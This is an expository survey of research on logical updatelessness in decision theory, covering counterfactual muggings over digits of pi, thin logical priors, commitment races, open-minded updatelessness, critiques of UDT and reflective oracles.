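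The test may be hard to find if the code is obscure, but Nesov thought the meaning of the question would determine which parts of the program to change. A commenter asked whether Nesov would also pay if the bet were on the parity of 0, and how Omega would compute a case in which 1 is even. Nesov answered that the principle is the same, but that the edit would be much harder because this fact affects far more of an agent's reasoning. The commenter maintained that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even. Omega's answer would depend on how it was programmed, and an agent that knew the details would rewrite itself to get the money. The commenter concluded that if such problems count, no decision procedure is reflectively consistent.

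A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are true, so Omega would go by whichever has the shorter proof. Slepnev liked the idea. Another reader asked why an agent should lose money because some digit happens to have a very short proof.

A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post that Demski wrote in 2018, works out an exact version. The agent searches short proofs, Omega searches medium ones, and only a long proof can settle the digit. Omega pays $10,000 if the digit is odd and it finds a proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays". For each action, the agent looks for a proof of what it would get in the even case and in the odd case, and adds the two amounts. It then pays:

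1. Paying gives −$100 in the even case and $10,000 in the odd case, for a total of $9,900. This has a short proof, because medium proofs are long enough to simulate the agent.
2. Refusing can give a higher total only if there is a medium proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays".
3. If the agent refuses, there is also a medium proof that it refuses.
4. Together, these would give a medium proof that the digit is odd, and by assumption there is none.

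The commenter who constructed this example was dissatisfied with it. We know that the digit is hard to determine, but the agent can't prove this. For all it can prove, there may be a medium proof that the digit is odd. In that case, Omega could prove every sentence that begins "if the digit is even", and would reward all agents alike. The agent therefore can't prove what would happen if it refused, and it pays only because paying is the only action whose results it can prove.

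Demski replied that a logical inductor could guess from experience that a digit is hard, and the commenter agreed that this might be enough. The agent could spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and then run it. This is essentially policy selection, which again leaves open how long to spend before choosing.

### Why an agent would bind its later self

Logical updatelessness means choosing a policy using the beliefs one had before computing certain mathematical facts, even after one knows them. The agent can remember what it has computed, and its policy can specify different actions for different results, but those results must not affect which policy it chooses.

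Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* explains why an agent without this property is unstable. An agent weighs each possible world by how probable it considers that world and how much it values what happens there, a combination Benson-Tilsen calls a "caring measure". The odd case has probability one half before the agent calculates the digit and zero afterwards, so the agent stops giving up anything for its sake. Its choices change just as they would if its values had changed. In the mugging, the agent's earlier self would spend up to $4,950 to force its later self to pay.

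Keeping the agent's values fixed by having it care only about the real world requires separating those values from its uncertainty about which world is real. Benson-Tilsen doubts that the values and the uncertainty separate neatly. The evidence always fits many possible worlds, so the agent has to trade off effects in some of them against effects in others. It acts the same whether the weights it gives those worlds are called probabilities or values.

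For ordinary observations, UDT solves this by choosing policies with a fixed prior. For calculations, nobody knows what to use instead.

### Garrabrant's second obstacle

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant describes a case in which an agent loses money because it knows a secret. The agent takes $5 or $10. A secret bit *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent learns it before choosing, the same way it learns theorems. There is also a predictor, which is far more powerful than the agent but doesn't learn *b* until much later. The agent gets a bonus only if *b* is 1. The bonus is at most $100 and grows with the predictor's confidence that the agent would take the $5 if *b* were 0.

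Garrabrant uses a random digit because such a powerful predictor could calculate a digit of pi. The predictor knows exactly what the agent would do for each value of *b*, so the four policies yield:

| Policy | Payoff if *b* = 0 | Payoff if *b* = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $5 if *b* = 0, $10 if *b* = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
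| $10 if *b* = 0, $5 if *b* = 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

An agent that acts on its current beliefs always takes the $10, because its present action can't affect its bonus. If *b* is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would do if *b* were 0. If *b* is 0, it can't get a bonus. It receives $10 on average. If it did not know *b*, it would learn to take the $5, because this predictor can foresee even its random experiments. It would then receive $55, which is $45 more than if it knew *b*.

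This situation is common. Someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer a question, so that her silence reveals nothing when she does have a secret. A poker player who bets high only with good cards shows her opponents when she has them. An agent that expects to learn *b* soon, and knows it will then take the $10 either way, has the same reason as Slepnev's AI to commit in advance.

A Bayesian agent can solve this problem by going back to its prior for *b* and choosing the best policy in the table, but a logical inductor has no prior to go back to.

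### Thin logical priors

Benson-Tilsen asks for a substitute, which he calls a thin logical prior. This would be a computable set of beliefs about mathematics that contains only a fixed stock of facts but still gives sensible answers about what would follow from each policy. It has to meet three requirements:

- Computing the prior more precisely must not add any facts to it. It must not start to treat a world as less likely because something the agent has just calculated is false there.
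- It must know what the available policies lead to, or the agent can't use it to choose between them.
- It must let the agent benefit from later calculations, however long they take.

These requirements are in tension, because working out what a policy leads to usually takes calculation, and the prior must not incorporate the results of such calculations. For ordinary uncertainty, a standard way to include only the given information is to choose the probability distribution with the greatest entropy among those consistent with it. Benson-Tilsen wants an equivalent for the results of calculations.

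What Benson-Tilsen calls a small prior is much easier to construct. The agent forms a limited set of beliefs once and uses them to decide which calculations to run and what to do with the results. Such an agent is probably stable, but this is uninteresting because all one can say about it is that it does whatever seemed best at one moment. He would accept a small prior if it contained enough knowledge for the agent to learn from later calculations and people understood it well.

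A thin prior could be a rule, rather than a single probability distribution, that takes a list of supposed results, such as "this program returns 1", and outputs beliefs about what else would be true. A single distribution would be enough if adding a result to the list always had the same effect as conditioning on it. But the rule could instead work like causal reasoning, in which supposing that someone changes a thing differs from learning that it has changed.

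The prior can include some mathematical knowledge from the beginning. The agent would then refuse bets against those facts, and no earlier version of it would have wanted it to accept them. Benson-Tilsen suspects that human judgment partly determines what makes a thin prior good, as it does in the choice of an ordinary prior. A commenter agreed, but expected that one could at least find a prior that was not actively bad.

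### Why universal inductors did not provide one

Garrabrant had hoped that *Universal Inductors* would lead to a logically updateless version of UDT. Unlike an ordinary logical inductor, a universal inductor is given no theorems. At each stage, it is a probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. If each place in the string stands for a mathematical sentence, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then conditioning the universal inductor on the theorems of PA gives a logical inductor for PA, and conditioning it on those of ZFC gives one for ZFC.

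The theorems enter only through conditioning, so it seems that one could recover a state of mathematical ignorance by leaving them out. One part of an agent could then do calculations, while another used the unconditioned probabilities to choose a policy that assigns an action to each possible set of results. This looks like UDT with theorems in place of observations.

It fails because the unconditioned inductor is uncertain about which theory is true, while the mugging requires uncertainty about what a particular program outputs. A universal inductor gives more probability to strings that a short program can produce, such as the binary digits of pi. A string that matches pi for a million places and then differs usually needs a longer program. After seeing enough digits of pi, the inductor therefore expects the rest, even if it has been given no axioms.

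Suppose that in the limit the inductor gives the whole infinite string of pi's digits a probability of 0.00099, and gives all strings that begin with pi's first million digits a total probability of 0.001. Conditional on those million digits, the probability that all later digits are also pi's is 0.00099/0.001, or 99%. Conditioning on more of pi's digits rules out more of the other strings, so this probability approaches 100%.

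The same happens as the inductor runs longer. Benson-Tilsen considers one that has received just enough of PA's axioms to define pi. At stage 10, it assigns a probability of about 50% to the 10^100th binary digit of pi being 0. By stage 10^100, this probability is close to 0 or 1, although the inductor has received no more axioms. Its traders have calculated the digit and bet on it, and we cannot use the inductor to find the probabilities it would have assigned if the calculation had come out differently.

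In *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), Diffractor works out what a universal inductor does in a mugging with a cost of $1 and a prize of $2. If the inductor is 99% sure that the digit is the one for which Omega pays, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $1 = $1.97. If it is 99% sure that the digit is the one for which Omega asks for money, the same policy is worth 0.01 × $2 − 0.99 × $1 = −$0.97. The inductor therefore adopts the policy of paying only when it expects Omega to pay it.

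Diffractor calls this the best outcome, since the agent sometimes gets the prize and never pays in reality. But it gets the prize only if Omega's simulation of the losing case leaves the agent's knowledge of the true digit intact. If Omega changes that knowledge too, the simulated agent refuses to pay. Omega can hardly change it completely, because the traders include every efficient method of calculating pi, including some that are encrypted and some that check their own work. To deceive all of them, Omega would have to alter more and more of mathematics.

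Omega could change only the calculations it recognises. Diffractor then imagines two inductors that both know the digit. One has most of its money with traders that calculate pi in ways Omega can't recognise, and only that one gets the prize. Diffractor considers this unfair because the payoff depends on how the agents think rather than on what they do.

### Averaging over a sequence of digits

In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski tries to do without a prior by considering a long sequence of muggings over consecutive digits of pi. About half the digits are even, so always paying earns about $4,950 per problem on average, and always refusing earns nothing. This average depends only on the real digits, so the agent can calculate it without imagining that any digit is different.

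The agent has a finite list of strategies. Before each new problem, it calculates what its average utility so far would have been under each strategy. It switches if another strategy's average exceeds that of its current one by more than a small margin ε. Demski proves that if the averages converge and early mistakes have no lasting effect, the agent's average ends up at most ε below that of the best strategy. Once the averages have almost settled, each switch has to bring a real improvement, so the agent can switch only a limited number of times.

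The agent can know the digit in its current problem and still pay. Demski compares this to pretending not to know which problem in the sequence it faces. An agent using asymptotic decision theory considers only the present problem, so it refuses to pay when it sees that the digit is even.

The proposal assumes a solution to the five-and-ten problem, because it takes for granted a trustworthy system of axioms for logical counterfactuals, which the agent needs to work out what other strategies would have earned. It also works only with a finite list of strategies and a positive ε, and the agent ignores any permanent effects of an early decision.

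Demski regards the choice of sequence as a major limitation. If the sequence contains only the problems in which the digit is even, always paying loses $100 each time, so the agent refuses, even though each problem is the same as before. The sequence therefore affects the agent's decision much as the prior does in UDT. Demski suggests using the broader sequence when in doubt, but he doesn't expect to find one that suits every purpose. He later wrote that policy selection is better in this respect because it doesn't need an arbitrary sequence.

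In a discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Omega asks for money because the second prime number is 3, and explains that it would have paid if the second prime were 4. Demski argued that the agent should decide by its own prior, not by what Omega considered likely, since some muggings are bad deals. The right decision also depends on how Omega chooses the question. If Omega searches for complicated falsehoods and offers a prize only if they are true, the agent should refuse to pay, even if it was unsure about them beforehand. If Omega uses a fair process that is equally likely to pick a truth or a falsehood, the agent might pay even when the prize depends on an obvious contradiction, because a policy of paying does well on average.

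### Who receives the gain

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes these muggings from problems like ASP. In ASP, the agent that takes only the opaque box is the one that receives the million. Demski calls such cases "all-upside". He calls counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside" because the agent that pays loses $100, while the gain goes to another possible self that the agent no longer believes in. Whether paying is a good policy then depends entirely on the prior.

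A commenter objected that in both cases the gain goes to a different possible self. In ASP, an agent that finds the box empty and takes only that box gets nothing. But a predictor that foresaw this policy would have filled the box, so the policy prevents the situation from arising. In the mugging, the agent that Omega asks for money exists whether or not it pays. Demski agreed and revised his account. In the new version, an all-upside choice rules out some possibilities in a way that is certainly an improvement, while a mixed-upside choice is a gamble. This makes all-upside choices easier to justify when the uncertainty is mathematical and nobody can say what the right prior is.

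*Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) uses a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 in both cases, so the odds no longer matter. An agent that considers only the actual case gets nothing. If a digit of pi replaces the coin, however, Omega still has to determine what the agent would have done had the digit been different.

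Asymptotic decision theory gets the all-upside cases right but not the mixed-upside ones. Policy selection handles both to some extent. Demski suggested using two mechanisms, one with strong guarantees for all-upside cases and another with weaker guarantees for mixed-upside ones. A commenter replied that handling only the all-upside cases isn't enough. If someone offers today to turn an agent into one that will pay in tomorrow's mugging, the agent should accept on ordinary expected-utility grounds. The commenter argued that any theory under which agents refuse to pay will therefore soon be replaced.

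Demski answered that reflective consistency may be incompatible with logical uncertainty. The agent has to be ignorant enough to accept the bet but know enough to understand it, and he saw no clear line between the two. His example is a mugging over whether a large number is prime. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if a random 100-digit number is not prime, and would have paid $10,000 if it were. About one such number in 230 is prime, so a policy of paying loses about $56 on average. If the agent first checks that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the chance that it is prime rises to about one in 61, and paying gains about $66 on average. A complete test would show that the number is not prime, and the agent would refuse again.

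## The costs of ignoring what one has worked out

An agent that disregards a calculation so that it can accept bets on mathematical facts may also lose the benefit of that calculation elsewhere. In 2024, Martín Soto argued that this trade-off is fundamental. For example, an agent might face a counterfactual mugging over the trillionth digit of pi. It won't pay if it lets its decisions depend on the digit, but if it doesn't, it can't use the digit where knowing it would help.

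An agent that could foresee every situation would avoid the problem by planning to use the digit if a quizmaster asks for it and to ignore it if Omega does. But agents can rarely foresee how a piece of knowledge will be useful. They also can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on everything they had learned.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning, since it responds to news as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the agent has to decide in advance, using its prior beliefs, which of its actions may depend on which information. If those beliefs are poor, the decision will be poor too, and the agent won't revise it later.

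The following example, with invented numbers, is not Soto's. An agent divides $100 with the same opponent a hundred times. Each time it demands a share, and if the opponent refuses, both get nothing. A firm opponent never lets the agent have more than $50. A flexible one foresees the agent's policy and does whatever earns it the most. The agent's prior gives a 10% chance that the opponent is firm. It compares two policies:

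- Always demand $90. A flexible opponent accepts and a firm one refuses, so the agent expects $8,100 in total.
- Demand $90, but drop to $50 after a refusal. A flexible opponent now refuses once, just as a firm one would, so the agent gets $4,950 from either.

The agent adopts the first policy, and the opponent refuses. A flexible opponent would have accepted, so this one must be firm, and the agent could still collect $50 from each of the 99 remaining deals. Instead it demands $90 every time and gets nothing. If the estimate that 10% of such opponents are firm was accurate, this is bad luck. But if 80% are firm, the policy earns only $1,800 on average. The agent doesn't change its demand after any number of refusals, because a policy that allowed this would have given flexible opponents a reason to refuse.

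A prior can allow for some of its own mistakes. Soto argues that it can't allow for all of them, and that it leaves out too much for an agent to make permanent commitments based on it.

### Commitment races

The agent in this example does well against flexible opponents because it fixes its policy first. If both sides try to do this, they enter what Daniel Kokotajlo calls a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In chicken, a driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver can then only swerve or crash. If both drivers do this at once, they crash. Agents that care only about consequences give in to credible threats, so each gains by committing before it learns what the other has done.

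An agent moves first in this sense if it commits itself before working out what the other will do, even if the other acted long ago. Thinking about an opponent is therefore risky, since even a rough guess about the opponent's incentives may reveal that it won't yield. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

Players who only want to be fair can also make incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have $100 to divide and the second player can use at most $50. The Nash solution gives each $50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first player about $67 and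 the second about $33. If the first player insists on $67 and the second on $50, their claims exceed $100 and each punishes the other.

Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents who foresee this problem may not avoid it. They would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing early, when it knows less. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he had been unable to make the resolution binding.

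A reader of Soto's argument did not see how updateless agents could race, since an agent that calculates its decision is only discovering what its algorithm was always going to return. Soto answered that the agents don't know this in advance. If an agent thinks its opponent's choice is independent of its own, it has no reason to race. But if it thinks the opponent may be simulating it, driving straight looks like a way to make the opponent swerve.

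In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could resist this kind of influence by committing itself before simulating its opponent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author then claimed only that the proposal might stop a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

Demski argued in 2019 that UDT makes the problem worse because a UDT agent wants the option of moving first in every game. When two such agents meet, each has less time to decide and must choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing an action. He called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Players usually learn what to expect of each other by playing repeatedly or imagining that they do, but a UDT agent has to choose its policy without first observing the other players.

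Slepnev replied that there is no best player of multiplayer games, since how well a player does depends on who else is playing. Demski accepted this, but still wanted a theory of games as satisfying as decision theory is for a single agent. A single agent may not know the best action, but it can at least work out which action is best given its uncertainty.

### Chicken against a UDT agent

In the discussion of Demski's argument, a commenter asked what a person should do in a game of chicken against a UDT agent with vastly more computing power. Let each driver get 0 for driving straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other drives straight, and −10 for a crash. The commenter would not swerve, for the following reason:

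1. Suppose the person drives straight.
2. The agent can simulate her, so it proves that she will drive straight.
3. It then compares −1 for swerving with −10 for a crash, and swerves.
4. The person can foresee all this without simulating the agent, so she drives straight and gets 0.

The agent under discussion was a proof-based version of UDT that compares the lower bounds it can prove on each action's utility. Its defender had suggested that it could prevent the situation from arising by deliberately crashing into a stubborn opponent. The commenter did not see how it would do that. Once this agent has proved that the opponent drives straight, it treats this as a fixed fact, whereas a logically updateless agent would not.

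The defender then said he would drive straight too, but only because he believes PA is consistent. Otherwise he would worry that the agent might falsely prove he would swerve, and crash into him. He can therefore predict the agent better than it can predict itself. The predictor in ASP has the same advantage.

A logically updateless agent could commit to driving straight no matter what it proves about the person. If she foresees this, she swerves. If she doesn't, or has already committed to driving straight, they crash, just as in the bargaining game where both players insist on $9.

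A reader of Soto's argument suggested a milder policy. The agent first offers a fair settlement, such as a coin toss to decide who swerves, which gives each driver −0.5 on average. If the opponent has committed to driving straight, the agent also drives straight with a probability just high enough to leave the opponent worse off than under the coin toss. With the payoffs above, any probability over 5% is enough. At 5%, the agent's own average is −1.45, compared with −1 if it always swerves. Soto liked the idea but doubted that it solves the general problem, because the opponent may have a different notion of fairness and be prepared to punish the agent for acting on its own notion.

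### Using every calculation

Another of Soto's readers proposed that agents should be updateless about observations but use the result of every calculation. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it need not enter a commitment race in ignorance. It still pays in an ordinary counterfactual mugging. But if the mugging depends on a digit of pi, it refuses to pay once it knows the digit. It would presumably also take both boxes in ASP, where it can calculate the prediction. The reader accepted such losses because muggings that depend on digits seem rare, and an agent that expects one could build another agent that will pay.

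Soto doubted that one can draw a sharp line between calculation and observation, and cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who rejected a similar distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Another commenter thought the line was clear enough, because unlimited computing power could settle any calculation but could not replace an observation.

Soto's main objection was that other agents may not follow the same rule. If they commit before calculating, an agent that always calculates first will give way. Building a successor that pays doesn't solve this, because the agent would have to decide what to build before thinking much about anything. The reader replied that he was offering a decision theory with known losses, not a complete solution.

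### Keeping the original prior

An agent can also stick to its prior and accept the consequences. Soto thinks that only complete updatelessness makes an agent fully stable, in the sense that it never gains by binding its later self. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) tests the appeal of this approach with a mugging that never ends. Omega tosses a coin once, then returns every week to ask for another $100 because of that toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. The comparison of policies is the same each week, so a UDT agent pays forever. Over fifty years, it would hand over $260,000 because it once had an even chance of $26 million.

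Some readers were happy to pay, but Demski expected others to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin. He later found a different example more persuasive. Suppose an agent's prior gave it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to update on evidence. Once it found itself on Earth, an ordinary agent would ignore the lizards, but a UDT agent would still try to please them by refusing to pay in counterfactual muggings.

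An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unexpected worlds, and a broad prior contains many strange possibilities of this kind. A commenter pointed out that other Bayesian agents have a similar problem, since such an agent might give up apples in case a god rewards this after death. Others suggested that worlds with opposite rewards might cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated how often the problem would arise, but he did not expect everything to cancel.

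Slepnev objected that ordinary UDT can learn, because its policy can depend on what it finds out. Suppose an agent doesn't yet know whether it values rainbows or puppies, but will find out before it acts. Making rainbows is worth 100 if it values rainbows, and making puppies is worth 90 if it values puppies. If the two are equally likely, the policy of making whichever it values is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50.

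Demski replied that this changes if each set of values also applies to what the agent would have made in the other case. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if the agent values rainbows and nothing if it values puppies, for an average of 100. Making whichever it values still averages 95. The UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even after discovering that it values puppies.

The case for keeping the prior also assumes that a UDT agent would never want to change its decision theory. Demski knows of no theorem proving this, and a commenter thought it was probably false. A person's decision about how to program an AI is perhaps correlated mainly with other people's decisions, while a decision the AI makes a thousand years later may be correlated with those of other AIs. The person might not want the AI to act on correlations that she doesn't share. Demski thought one could exclude such cases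 by assuming that the world responds only to the agent's policy, not to how or when the agent chooses it. The commenter considered this a big assumption.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, look for a way to correct a prior without updating in the usual sense. They are concerned with agents that have not even thought of some relevant possibility. In their version of chicken, Alice plays against a perfect predictor that responds in the best way to her policy. The predictor moves first and Alice sees its move. The payoffs are as before:

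- If Alice always drives straight, the predictor swerves and she gets 0.
- If she swerves whenever the predictor drives straight, it drives straight and she gets −1.

Suppose that, with probability *c*, the predictor is crazy and drives straight regardless. Always driving straight is worth −10*c* to Alice, and giving way is worth −1. She should give way only if *c* is above one tenth.

Suppose Alice has never considered crazy predictors, so she plans to drive straight. The predictor drives straight, and she only then realizes that it might be crazy. A closed-minded agent would stick to its plan, while an open-minded one would ask what probability it should have given this possibility at the start, then follow the policy that would have been best under that prior. If Alice settles on one half, driving straight had an expected value of −5, so she swerves. If she settles on 5%, it had an expected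 value of −0.5, so she still drives straight. In both cases, she corrects her prior without treating the predictor's move as evidence that it is crazy.

A normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that driving straight will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, it drives straight, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Alice could refuse to revise her policy whenever doing so would expose her to exploitation. But she would then follow a policy that she now thinks was worth −5 from the start, even though she thinks another was worth −1. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its corrected prior. They prefer the agent that is sometimes exploited. They leave open how to choose the corrected prior and how to extend the theory to mathematics, and note that an open-minded agent may sometimes have reason to make itself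 closed-minded.

Demski would let an agent revise its prior for a broader reason, which is that the agent may be uncertain which prior is right. Suppose people could give an AI the correct values but could not decide between two priors, one of which would lead to disaster. They would want the AI to find out which prior was right and use it, rather than act forever on an equal mixture of the two. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors.

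Demski considers a rule under which an agent at time *t* acts on the beliefs it had at an earlier time *f*(*t*), where *f* grows without limit. The rule resembles the early stage in policy selection, but it also applies to observations. An agent following it eventually stops paying the Omega that comes every week. This makes the agent inconsistent over time, since its earlier self would have wanted it to keep paying. Demski uses the rule to show that UDT can conflict with learning, but he doesn't claim that rational agents must follow it.

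Soto objected that an agent can't tell in general which revisions are safe, because someone might punish exactly the revision it makes. Demski answered that an agent can pay some of the time and so keep part of the benefit. Suppose it has $500 and Omega will come five times. If it maximizes the product of its final amounts under the two results of the toss, it pays twice and ends up with $300 or $20,500. Soto replied that for each payment the agent still has to choose between the benefits of updating and those of not updating.

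### Wei Dai's doubts

By 2023, Wei Dai himself was no longer sure that UDT was "even on the right track". In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he listed seven problems that he had worked on, or hoped others would solve, before he mostly left decision theory for the study of philosophical method:

- People seem to care specially about themselves, as opposed to their copies. Such values are not reflectively consistent, and UDT simply leaves them out.
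- Commitment races also arise in the order in which agents work things out, and it is unclear how to make logical updatelessness work.
- UDT treats rival views about how to reason from one's own existence as different preferences. This may be wrong, and if it is right, it is unclear where the preferences come from.
- A few CDT agents do better than the UDT agents around them in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, if nobody knows who is who.
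- Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- UDT assumes that agents know their own source code, which people do not.
- Nobody knows how to define logical counterfactuals, or whether a definition would lead to reasonable decisions.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier illustrate the problem with CDT agents. Suppose 10% of the players are CDT agents, which always defect. If the UDT agents all cooperate, they average 1.8 each, compared with 1 if they all defect. But the CDT agents then average 2.8. A commenter argued that the smaller group benefits because its members don't care about the larger one, whatever decision theory they use. Dai answered that a minority of UDT agents among CDT agents would have no such advantage. He was troubled that a CDT agent in this position has no reason to become more like a UDT agent, although supporters of UDT had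 argued that other agents would want to adopt it.

In the same discussion, Dai said that UDT had once looked like clear progress because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew the remaining ones would stay open for so long. When another researcher summarized Dai's view as being that UDT might have been a wrong turn entirely, Dai replied that this was a little stronger than he would put it, "but basically yes".

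Dai still saw a problem that UDT was meant to solve. In a later comment on Soto's argument, he considered agents that plan by predicting their own future choices. Such an agent knows that it won't pay in a counterfactual mugging, so it never makes a plan it won't carry out. But if it could rewrite itself before the coin toss, it would still make itself an agent that pays.

### Consistency against learning

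*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 post, argues that UDT takes the reasonable demand for consistency too far. Bayesian theory requires an agent's beliefs to fit together and to change consistently as evidence comes in. It gives little guidance on which prior to start with, and a prior that doesn't reflect reality is just a mistaken belief. For an ordinary agent, a mistaken prior usually matters less and less, because reasonable priors tend to agree after enough evidence. An updateless agent can't rely on this convergence, because it continues to choose its policy by its original prior.

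The problem gets worse the earlier the prior is. In its strongest form, UDT has an agent keep commitments it would have made before it existed, in case someone was deciding whether to create it. At that point it would know only what it could work out about the world by pure reason. If it is also updateless about mathematics, it may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about a mathematical fact.

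The post suggests an alternative, "Son of EDT", an EDT agent that uses everything it currently knows to choose commitments for the future. Such an agent one-boxes in Newcomb problems that it anticipated, but doesn't try to keep promises it might have made before it existed. The post acknowledges that this agent could start rewriting itself as soon as it is switched on, when it knows almost nothing. EDT agents also don't generally choose successors that use EDT, so the result might be a series of changes that nobody can describe as a theory.

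The main criticism seems right to me, but it applies more to UDT with a carelessly chosen prior than to UDT itself. In Dai's urn example, the UDT agent learns as well as any Bayesian. It goes wrong only where its prior gives too much weight to worlds that reward it for ignoring evidence. According to the post, a carefully built prior might make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is well informed, but the post doesn't construct one.

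The point about mathematics is harder to answer. A logical inductor's early beliefs are almost arbitrary, so there is little reason to let them determine an agent's policy forever. Son of EDT faces the same difficulty, because it has to decide how long to think before it binds itself.

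## Frameworks that change the assumptions

Most proposals so far keep UDT's set-up and change how the agent proves, explores or commits itself, but other researchers have changed the set-up. Reflective oracles give an agent and its predictor equal power. Infra-Bayesianism gives the agent a set of probability distributions instead of a single prior. Demski and two co-authors assume that an agent can sensibly estimate the value of its options, and determine when such an agent would want to replace its own decision procedure.

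### Oracles for agents of equal power

A halting oracle lets an agent predict any ordinary program, but not another agent that also has a halting oracle. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) explained that the second agent could find out what the first expects it to do and then do the opposite. Game theorists could therefore model a strong player who understands a weak one, but not two equally strong players who reason about each other.

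Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. The oracle answers whether a program returns 1 with probability above a number *p*. The program may toss coins and call the same oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

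Suppose a program queries whether it returns 1 with probability above ½, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

1. Suppose the oracle answers yes more than half the time. The program then returns 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always answer no.
2. Suppose the oracle answers yes less than half the time. The program then returns 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes.
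3. The oracle must therefore answer yes exactly half the time. The program then returns 1 with a probability of exactly ½, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

An oracle that never randomized would have no consistent answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single reflective oracle can follow these rules for every program that is certain to halt and return 0 or 1.

An agent can use the oracle to ask which of its actions has the higher expected utility. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and otherwise the second wins. If the first player were more likely to show heads, the second would always show tails, and the first would then always show tails too. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players show heads or tails with equal probability. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies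 in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Agents that use the oracle this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle.

These agents follow causal decision theory. They defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma even against exact copies of themselves, because mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

They solve a close variant of the five-and-ten problem, in which the world pays $20 for one action and $15 for the other. The agent takes the $20. It doesn't search for proofs, so a Löbian argument can't mislead it. But it also doesn't have to work out what would happen if it took the $15, because its designer supplies a second program that takes any action as input and returns the result. UDT lacks the theory of logical counterfactuals that was supposed to provide this program.

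Giving the agent and its predictor the same reflective oracle also rules out ASP, because the agent can no longer compute things that the predictor cannot. With second-level oracles, that difference in power remained, and the agent with the better oracle lost. But a shared reflective oracle doesn't correct the error behind ASP. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem still takes both boxes, and a predictor that queries the oracle will predict this and leave the opaque box empty. To get the million, the agent needs a model that connects its action to the prediction, which the oracle doesn't provide. If the predictor has no access to the oracle, it is again weaker than the agent, and ASP returns.

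### Learning to predict one's equals

Agents with a reflective oracle can also learn how others behave. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game can learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a "grain of truth". The condition is hard to guarantee because the best reply to a list of strategies is usually not on the list, and adding it changes which reply is best.

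Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a list of possible strategies. Each strategy cooperates up to some round and defects afterwards, but if anyone defects earlier, it defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also on the list. But the list is narrow, and the players must know which game they are playing.

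In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein found a much larger class, consisting of every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. Such a program can reason about beliefs over the whole class and still belong to it. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues correct and extend this work. They prove that Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game, but not each other's strategies, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium.

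Bayesian agents that don't know the game, or even that other players exist, may consider the necessary experiments too dangerous. Thompson sampling solves this by having each agent occasionally draw a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and act for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The probability that each player's strategy is nearly the best reply to the others then approaches 1.

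Some reflective oracles are also limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate their answers ever more closely, although nobody can tell how close it has come. A more serious limitation is that all the players must share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, but more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

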